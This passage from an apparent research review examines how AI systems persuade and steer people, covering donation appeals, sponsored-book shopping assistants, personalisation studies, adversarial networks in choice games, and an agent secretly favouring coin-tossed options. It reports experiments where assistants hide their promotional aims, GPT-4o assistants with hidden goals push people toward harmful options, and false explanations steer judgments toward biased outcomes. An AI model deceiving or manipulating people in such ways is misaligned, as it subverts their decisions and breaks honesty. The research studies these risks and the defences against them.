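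In the last of the contests with human experts, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap is estimated more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

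Much of the AI's advantage over canvassers came from donors giving larger amounts. The share of people who donated was only six percentage points higher after talking with the AI.

### Shopping assistants

The choice in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues also had real consequences, because participants expected to receive the book they picked. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

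Telling the assistant to persuade people, instead of describing the books neutrally, raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The instruction must have changed the outcome for at least 34 people in 100. If it put nobody off sponsored books, it led nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else to choose one.

The researchers also tested whether people could protect themselves if they knew about the promotion, and whether the assistant could hide it.

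| Assistant | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels made little difference to what people chose, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. An assistant that hid its aim persuaded fewer people, but it still did much better than neutral descriptions.

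People who had been steered did not seem to value their books less. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, people in every group kept the book about equally often. After learning which books were sponsored, about five in 100 people in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money.

The assistants often tailored their pitch by linking a sponsored book to what the customer had said. But customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. These tactics weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison can't establish which of them changed people's choices. It does suggest that an assistant can steer people without knowing much about them, if it controls how all the options are presented.

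### When would knowing the person help?

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known about the individual. It can increase persuasion only if different people respond best to different messages and the system can tell which message suits whom. For example, a hypothetical campaign with one argument about fairness and one about cost would gain nothing from personalisation if everyone responded best to the fairness argument.

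| | Fairness argument | Cost argument |
|---|---|---|
| People like Ana | +8 points | +4 points |
| People like Ben | +4 points | +8 points |

If the two groups are the same size, sending everyone the same argument moves people by six points on average. Matching every person to the right argument raises this to eight. But if the campaign identifies the right group only 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 points, a gain of 0.4 over sending everyone the same argument. If it always picks the wrong group, the average falls to four, two points worse than not matching at all.

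Suppose instead that the fairness argument moves people like Ana by eight points and people like Ben by seven, while the cost argument moves both groups by five. The campaign should send everyone the fairness argument, and perfect information about each person would add nothing. A system may therefore gain little from personalisation because it can't judge people's traits accurately, as with the weak estimates of personality from people's writing, or because the same arguments work best on nearly everyone.

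### The early evidence for tailored messages

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from three field experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They showed online ads to more than 3.5 million people, matching some ads to people's extraversion or openness to experience. Matched ads received up to 40% more clicks and led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These increases are relative, so if one viewer in 10,000 would otherwise buy a product, a 50% increase means 1.5 buyers in 10,000.

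Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that the design could not show that matching caused the increase. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that an advertising platform's algorithm is designed to show each ad to the users most likely to respond to it, so two ads reach different kinds of people. If the algorithm happens to show the matched ad to people who shop online more often, that ad will sell more even if matching has no effect. This is the same problem as crediting a recommender for viewers who would have watched a title anyway.

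Experiments that randomly assign people to messages avoid the problem, but their results have been mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's psychological profiles. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were more influential than untailored ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) also reports that political ads were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities, even after a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

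*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes weaker results for personalisation. In a 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each person, but its tailored political messages were no more persuasive on average than a well-written generic message. In another study, tests on simulated people suggested that a personalised chatbot would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people's behaviour did not change significantly more than it did without personalisation.

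The same review counts a well-known experiment on conspiracy theories as a success for personalisation. GPT-4 argued against each person's own version of a theory and reduced belief in it by about 21%, an effect that lasted at least two months. But that figure measures the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much came from addressing each person's particular reasons and how much came from simply hearing good arguments.

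### A large test of what makes AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much personalisation and other methods make AI more persuasive. Their experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

| Change | Gain in average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
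| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply that another model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest put the person's initial rating, and their explanation of it, in the model's prompt. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, when training the model or choosing its replies. None of these methods added more than one point in any experiment. The overall gain was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), so it was probably real but small. A conversation with the basic prompt moved people by 8.3 points, and personalisation added about a twentieth to that.

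All the models in this comparison could respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure the value of having information about someone in advance, not of responding to what they write.

### Debates, donation appeals and advertisements

A smaller experiment had seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who lacked them.

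That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it has. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but that result came from a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the increase in the odds at 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so the benefit could be large or zero. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

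The evidence on donation appeals is similarly uncertain. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 people each. Each person saw six short posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. A language model wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

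In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader raised less. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader received 11.0%, about the same as generic ones.

The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring helped only in the second. The human writers had changed, and in the second experiment they wrote for people like themselves. That may have helped, but the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. The design may exaggerate how much a charity would gain from tailoring. The posts competed for the same ten cents, so some of the extra money for a tailored appeal probably came from the other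 charities on the page.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written ads with ads by human experts. When both were tailored to personality, people preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. When both used general appeals, such as authority or scarcity, people preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. These results compare AI and human writers on each task, but they don't show whether tailored ads work better than general ones. People also chose the ad they preferred, which may not be the one that would make them buy.

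### Reading the body

Personal data may be more useful if it shows how someone is reacting in real time. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and talked with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. The participants did not know this during the first two of their four conversations.

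While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing data. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it. Sensing was associated with an average extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.06 and 1.07.

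That would be a large benefit compared with the other results on personalisation, but it may not come from the body data. When sensing was on, the chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have been more persuasive even without the body data. A better test would give the chatbot the same instructions in every conversation but sometimes feed it another person's data. If people moved just as far, the benefit would not depend on their own data. The study had only 24 participants, so the result also needs repeating.

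### What an average hides

A five-point average shift could come from very different patterns.

| Who moves | How far they move | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 points | 5 |
| One person in four | 20 points | 5 |
| One person in twenty | 100 points | 5 |
| Half towards the message, half away from it | +20 and −10 points | 5 |

In the first case, the system has a weak influence on everyone. In the third, it has complete control over a few people and none over the rest. At least one in twenty people would have to move to produce the average, because nobody can move more than 100 points on the scale.

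Looking at how far each person moved helps, but some people would have moved without any persuasion because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question again. In the headset experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 37 of 93 conversations, moved away in 12 and stayed the same in 44. Some of the movement in each direction may have been noise.

In the contests with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various kinds of human persuader. Some of those who switched may have moved only a few points, from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. Slightly more than half of the opponents still did not support the policy after talking with the most persuasive systems in the study, so an AI that reliably wins over more people than an expert does still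 can't reliably win over a particular person.

An average effect of zero can also hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that studies of online campaigns pay too little attention to differences between groups. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but changed it in some groups. Such findings need care because researchers who examine enough groups will find apparent effects in some by chance.

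### Can anyone predict who will move?

The clearest pattern is that persuasion affects people differently depending on what they already think. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the petition at first, while signing increased mostly among those who did. A conversation can't do much to change the opinion of someone who already agrees with a petition, but it may get them to sign. Someone who opposes the petition may come to dislike it less and still not sign.

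A campaign that wants signatures may therefore benefit most from knowing whether someone already agrees, because that would help it decide whom to approach even if it did nothing to improve the message. Similarly, the financial aid reminders worked best on students with a moderate chance of applying. Knowing the person may help more with choosing an audience than with choosing words, though these experiments did not compare the two directly.

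Other characteristics have been less informative. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics affected the AI's lead, and only two clearly did. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, who also had less room to become more favourable. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, so they are only indirect evidence about who is easiest to persuade.

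Comparing groups is also much easier than predicting how far one person will move. To test individual predictions, researchers could train a model on some of the conversations, use it to rank new people by how much they are likely to shift, and then randomly assign those people to a persuasive chat or a control chat. If the model worked, the effect of persuasion would be largest among the people it ranked highest.

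### From paid conversations to everyday life

Researchers disagree about how much these effects matter outside experiments. The main reasons for doubt are that people's attention is hard to get, they also hear other messages, and the effects fade.

People in the experiments were paid to spend several minutes reading arguments, whereas a campaign first has to persuade voters to start the conversation. If one voter in 100 talks to its chatbot and those voters move by 13 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.13 points. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more.

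People seemed to need little pressure to keep talking. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges. Although these people had signed up for a paid study, the result suggests that getting someone to start may be harder than getting them to continue. Political campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, according to reports cited in the 2026 study.

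The experiments did not test competing messages, because each conversation had one persuader arguing for one side. In an election, the same voter may hear from both sides, and if the two campaigns use equally persuasive systems, their effects could largely cancel out. Much less would cancel if one side had a better system or could reach more people with it.

The evidence on whether persuasion fades is more direct. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 study followed people for longer.

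| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect on opinions | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, or 1.9 points. That is notable after a single 14-minute conversation, and hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But if the chatbot in the earlier example reached one voter in 100, the average shift across the electorate would by then be only 0.02 points. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

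Fading matters less when people decide on the spot. Someone who signs a petition or buys a book at the end of a conversation has already acted, even if they would feel differently a month later. A shopping assistant also has less trouble getting attention, because customers come to it for help, and it can present every option they see. The laboratory results may therefore apply better to shopping than to elections. But the e-book experiment was an easy case for the assistant, since participants did not pay for the book and could choose among thousands of titles, many of which they might have liked. People spending a month's wages on a laptop would have more reason to check what the assistant told them.

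## Can a system steer one person by adapting to each response, and can that person resist?

Adaptive steering means choosing each move based on how the person responded to the last one. A persuasion system can do this even if it has no information about a customer when a conversation starts, because each reply helps show whether the last argument worked. Similarly, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off.

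Suppose an assistant has three arguments for a book, and exactly one of them would persuade Ana. If the assistant picks one at random, it will succeed a third of the time. If it can see that an argument has failed and try another, it will always succeed within three attempts, just as if it had known the right argument from the start. But if there is a 50% chance that Ana leaves after each failed argument, its chance of success falls to 58%.

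Feedback can replace advance knowledge of a person only if the system gets several attempts and at least one of its possible moves works. If a system has three arguments to try on Ana and none of them would persuade her, watching her replies won't help.

### A neural network trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for steering choices in simple games:

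1. They recorded people playing a game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to imitate them, by predicting each choice from the player's earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to control the game. It practised against the imitation and earned points whenever the imitation made the choice the researchers wanted. Practising on real people would have taken far too long.
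3. They tried the adversary on new people. The first network kept track of each person's choices, and the adversary used this running summary to decide what to do next.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't steer people toward its target square simply by paying them more often for choosing it. The imitation of human players was based on 484 earlier players. The 157 new players chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had treated the squares equally.

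Equal rewards can have unequal effects because people find a reward only if they choose a square while it holds one. In simulated games, the adversary usually placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

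The adversary could start without any information about a player, but it needed a good model of how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against a standard learning algorithm, then tested it on the model that imitated people. It steered only 58% of choices to the target, compared with 76% for the adversary trained against the imitation model itself.

In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared and received no information about people's responses. Even so, the 139 people who faced it made slightly more errors, an average of 11.7 in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the symbols came in random order.

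In the last game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner whose repayments were random. Another adversary, trained to make both players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them. If someone invested ten units, for example, it would return about a third of the tripled 30, leaving each player with about 20.

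### The choice-engineering competition

The game with two squares came from a competition for researchers that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Each entry had to spread 25 rewards over 100 trials for each of two options and make people prefer one of them. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule, the same for everyone, or a program that adapted to each player's choices.

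There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, so nobody could test them all on people. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether designs based on mathematical models, which they called choice engineering, would beat designs based on psychological rules of thumb. They first ran simulations with an artificial player that estimated each option's average reward from experience and usually chose the one with the higher estimate.

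| Schedule | Simulated choices of the target |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: the target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Fixed, designed with the correct model of the player | 64% |
| Adaptive, designed with the correct model | 70% |
| Fixed, designed with a wrong model | 53% |
| Adaptive, designed with a wrong model | 52% |

Adapting helped only when the designer had the right model. With the wrong model, the adaptive program had more information about the player's choices but used it badly.

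The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. The most successful was RaCaS, an adaptive program that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Its designers guessed that people like to find a pattern and stay with it, so RaCaS rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program had no mathematical model of choice. The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' neural network.

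A player's own experience made the target look better than the other option. Suppose, close to the average, that someone chooses the target 70 times and finds 19 rewards, and chooses the other option 30 times and finds six. The target rewarded 27% of those choices and the other option 20%, although both had the same number of rewards available. People who split their choices about evenly found 28 rewards in total on average, while the rest found 24.6.

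Adapting to each player accounted for only part of RaCaS's effect. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best fixed schedule, which treated every player alike, steered about 64% of choices to the target. That result did not differ significantly from that of the competition's best fixed schedule, which RaCaS beat by about five percentage points. A fixed schedule therefore achieved roughly three quarters of RaCaS's shift away from 50%.

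Dan and Loewenstein, with Ori Plonsky, reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the best schedule used the CATIE model, which combines past rewards, recent trends, habit and exploration. That result probably refers only to fixed schedules, which would explain why it seems to conflict with the success of RaCaS. Even among fixed schedules, the RaCaS team's intuitive design did about as well as the winner, so the competition is little evidence that steering people requires mathematical models.

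### What the steering changes

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller neural network to study how such schedules affect people. The network was simple enough for them to calculate where a player's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For repeated unrewarded choices of one option, that settling point moved from 44% to 75% under adversarial schedules (−0.24 to +1.11 in log odds). The settling points for rewarded choices did not change significantly.

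George and colleagues' more detailed abstract says the schedules changed only specific parts of the pattern of decision making. Another abstract of the research says the "entire" pattern changed, but the narrower description fits the results better. The steering seems to have worked mainly by changing how people responded to winning nothing, which makes sense if occasional rewards teach people to keep going after a miss.

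George and colleagues also found that a player's baseline pattern predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60, and they classed 36% of players as resistant. If susceptibility means the change from a person's baseline, some of this correlation would be automatic. For example, if everyone ended up with the same preference, those who started furthest from it would have changed the most. A stronger test would measure people's baselines in one session and try to steer them in another.

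### From one-cent rewards to real decisions

When CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, publicised the work of Dezfouli and colleagues, Dezfouli called it theoretical but said its implications were "potentially quite staggering". Steering was unusually easy in these games because people had no reason to prefer either square, they made many choices in quick succession, and the adversary controlled everything they learned about the options. Being steered by RaCaS cost them only about three cents.

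A system trying to steer someone buying a house would get few chances to learn from its mistakes, because the buyer makes the decision only once. The buyer also cares a great deal about the result and can ask a surveyor. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented. It found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful studies. RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations in a controlled game, which is therefore poor evidence of a large effect elsewhere.

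The results probably apply best to apps that involve many small choices and control the rewards, such as a mobile game that decides when to give out prizes. But people can close an app, whereas the players in these experiments had agreed to finish the game. Even in the experiments, about three choices in ten went against the target, so the systems did not steer players reliably.

### Assistants with hidden goals

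Conversations give a system fewer chances to adapt, but each response contains much more information. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in situations such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

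All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, scoring 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Share of cases | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
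|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision, and the list of tactics did not raise them further. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the helpful assistant, which would make the financial effect about 27 points. These shares count a switch to any harmful option, so they overstate how often the assistant got people to choose the one it promoted.

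All three assistants had the person's scores on a short personality test and could respond to what the person wrote, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the scores from the effect of adapting. To measure the effect of adapting, researchers could compare one of these assistants with one that sends prewritten messages of the same length.

The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants had no money at stake, the products had no brands, and the researchers assigned each person's needs and budget. People choosing for themselves would have their own preferences, which could help them resist.

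### Changing the explanation instead of the advice

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, steered people without adapting to them. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. In each case, an AI gave a recommendation with scores that were supposed to show how much each fact had contributed to it.

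The researchers collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained one model to predict how people in general would respond to a recommendation and its explanation. The model was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. For each new case, they then chose a target decision and searched for the explanation most likely to produce it, according to the model. They left the AI's recommendation unchanged, and the false explanation had to support it.

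In the income task, the manipulated explanations were meant to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners. In the reoffending task, they were meant to make people judge Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. Between 65 and 92 people saw the manipulated explanations in each task.

In three of the four tasks, people who saw explanations based on a model of human decisions made errors that were significantly more unequal between groups, on at least one of two measures, than the errors of people who saw ordinary explanations. The result for the fourth task, toxic text, was only marginal. In the bias task, the explanations made people's judgements less fair even though the model predicted only 65% of decisions correctly. A system can therefore shift a group's decisions even with a rather poor model of the group's members.

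People rated the false explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones. When Li and Yin used the same method with targets that were more likely to be correct, people's accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

### Can people make themselves unpredictable?

Choosing at random is one defence against a system that looks for patterns, but people are bad at it. In the 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon built a "mind-reading machine" that tried to guess which of two options a player would choose. It recorded what the player did in situations such as having just won twice in a row with the same choice. If the player had responded the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that response again. Otherwise it guessed at random. It won more often than it lost against people.

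The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a similar program, now available online as the "Aaronson oracle". People repeatedly press one of two keys, as randomly as they can. The program looks at the last five presses and predicts the key that the person has pressed more often after that sequence. There are only 32 possible five-press sequences, so it learns quickly. Aaronson found that it was typically right about 70% of the time.

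A person can defeat any such program by tossing a fair coin for each choice. Past choices then contain no information about the next one, so every method of prediction will be right half the time on average. Coin tosses would also have worked against RaCaS and the neural network. A person using them would have chosen the target 50% of the time and found 25 of the 50 rewards on average, almost exactly as many as people found against RaCaS.

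For most decisions, tossing a coin has a much bigger downside, because a coin ignores what the person wants. Tossing one only occasionally gives little protection. If Ana's choices are otherwise perfectly predictable and she tosses a coin for one in five, a predictor can still be right 90% of the time. A coin also can't help with options Ana never sees. If a shopping assistant mentions only two books, both sponsored, she will get a sponsored book whichever way the coin lands.

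### Proving a prediction wrong

Someone who hears a prediction can do the opposite. If Ana always does this, every prediction she hears about whether she will watch a film will be wrong, though a prediction kept secret from her could still be right.

A system can still influence Ana if she defies every prediction it makes about her. Once it detects this habit, it can get her to watch the film by telling her that she won't.

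In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. The forecaster has to know how people will react, and the outcome has to change smoothly as the forecast changes.

Suppose 600 members of a gym would come on Monday evening if there were no forecast. When the gym publishes one, some members stay away to avoid the crowd, one for every two people in the forecast. If the gym announces 600, only 300 will come. The correct forecast, F, has to satisfy:

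F = 600 − F/2

The solution is 400. If the gym announces 400, then 200 members stay away and 400 come.

There may be no correct forecast if people's reaction to it isn't smooth. If 600 members come whenever the forecast is below 400 and nobody comes otherwise, any number the gym announces will be wrong. Ana's reaction jumps in the same way when she does the opposite of what the service predicts. But if she only becomes less keen to watch as the announced chance rises, the announcement can still be correct. For example, if her chance of watching is 90% minus half the announced chance, it will be 60% when the service announces 60%.

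People don't seem to defy real predictions very often. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) studied a game in which one person decides how much of a sum to give another. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict from a person's demographic details whether they would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Some people saw the prediction about them before deciding.

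People who saw the prediction were not significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range, though they tended to give somewhat less within it. But people who generally dislike having their freedom restricted gave significantly less than predicted. Giving fell most when another person had chosen not to show participants the prediction. Those participants had not seen a number to defy, so something else must have caused the drop.

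Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often when they believed the test was fairly or very accurate. The predictions were not real, and defying them had no consequences. When Adomavicius and colleagues showed people false predictions of their ratings, most people instead moved their ratings towards the predictions. Whether people follow or defy a prediction may depend on whether they see it as useful information or as a threat to their freedom.

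### Warnings and arguing back

Warnings about a system's motives did little to protect people who were choosing e-books or looking at political ads. Among people who discussed financial decisions in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 28.9% of those whose assistant had a list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had no list. But the two assistants led people to harmful options about equally often.

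Doubting a system's competence may help more, as it did in the experiment with false predicted ratings for a comedy. Someone who thinks a recommender is unfinished has a reason to discount its predicted ratings, but a shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label still has to work out which of the assistant's claims to discount.

People can also resist by arguing, but they seem less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

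Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind because they think it has no real opinions or its position is fixed in its code, so they raise fewer objections and put less effort into defending their own view. Arguing back may be an imperfect defence against an adaptive system, since each objection gives it something to answer. But if Tomaino's explanation is right, notifying people that they are talking to an AI could make some of them easier to persuade, at least on questions where they have little at stake.

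## Does being predictable make a person open to manipulation?

Many people worry about prediction because they expect it to lead to control. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Companies can predict people's choices.
2. Anyone who can predict a person's choices knows how that person would respond to each possible influence.
3. Anyone who knows this can pick the influence that leads to the choice they want.
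4. Companies can therefore reliably steer people.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) come close to taking the second step in *Online Manipulation* when they write that data on people's interests, habits and emotional states provides "everything a would-be manipulator needs to know" about how to subvert their decisions.

### From predicting choices to predicting responses

The first step is true of some choices, such as which songs people will replay, but much less true of how a particular person will answer an unfamiliar question. The second step is the weakest. A forecast of Ana's choice is usually a single number, the chance that she will choose something under the conditions in which the company collected its data. To steer her, the company needs a separate estimate of how likely she is to choose it after each action the company could take.

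In this invented example, three shoppers each have a 90% chance of buying their usual brand of coffee.

| | Shop as usual | Coupon for a rival brand | Rival brand moved to eye level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 88% | 30% |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| Cara | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose three customers always buy the same coffee from a shop. Ana buys whatever is at eye level, Ben buys whatever is cheapest, and Cara likes that coffee. If the shop has never changed its shelves or prices, their purchase records will look the same, and a model trained on those records will predict all three equally well. But the shop couldn't use the model to tell whose choice a coupon would change.

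Someone could defend the argument by defining "predict" to include predicting how people respond to influence. The second step would then be true by definition, but the first would need much stronger evidence than it has. Viewing logs, repeated surveys and personality scores mostly show what people do when nobody is trying to change it. To learn how people respond to an influence, a company has to try it on them.

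The third step can fail even when someone knows every response in advance. Suppose Ben is certain that his friend, a building inspector, would refuse any bribe he could offer her to approve an unsafe building. Knowing this doesn't help him get the building approved. She is also free in the ordinary sense, because nobody forces her to refuse and she would approve the building if it were safe. An inspector who accepted a third of the bribes she was offered would be harder to predict but much easier to corrupt.

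### Steering people without predicting them

People can also be open to influence from someone who has no model of them. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the form assumed they were not donors unless they said otherwise, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when it assumed they were. Everyone in a group saw the same form, so the 40-point difference did not depend on predicting individual choices. The decision was hypothetical, though, and many people may have had no firm view.

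Pressure can work on most people even when forecasters expect it to work on almost no one. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would continue to the highest level, but 26 of the 40 men did.

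### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in an experiment that it published in October 2026. The full account is by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

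1. Fifty people with experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what causes what, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. Their task was to recommend whether to expand or end an advisory programme for its members.
2. They faced four analytical decisions and then the final recommendation. Each had two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them all. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produced.
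3. For each person and each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The participants did not know this.
4. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, hidden instructions told the agent to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. People worked with it for about an hour.
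5. Afterwards, the participants explained their choices.

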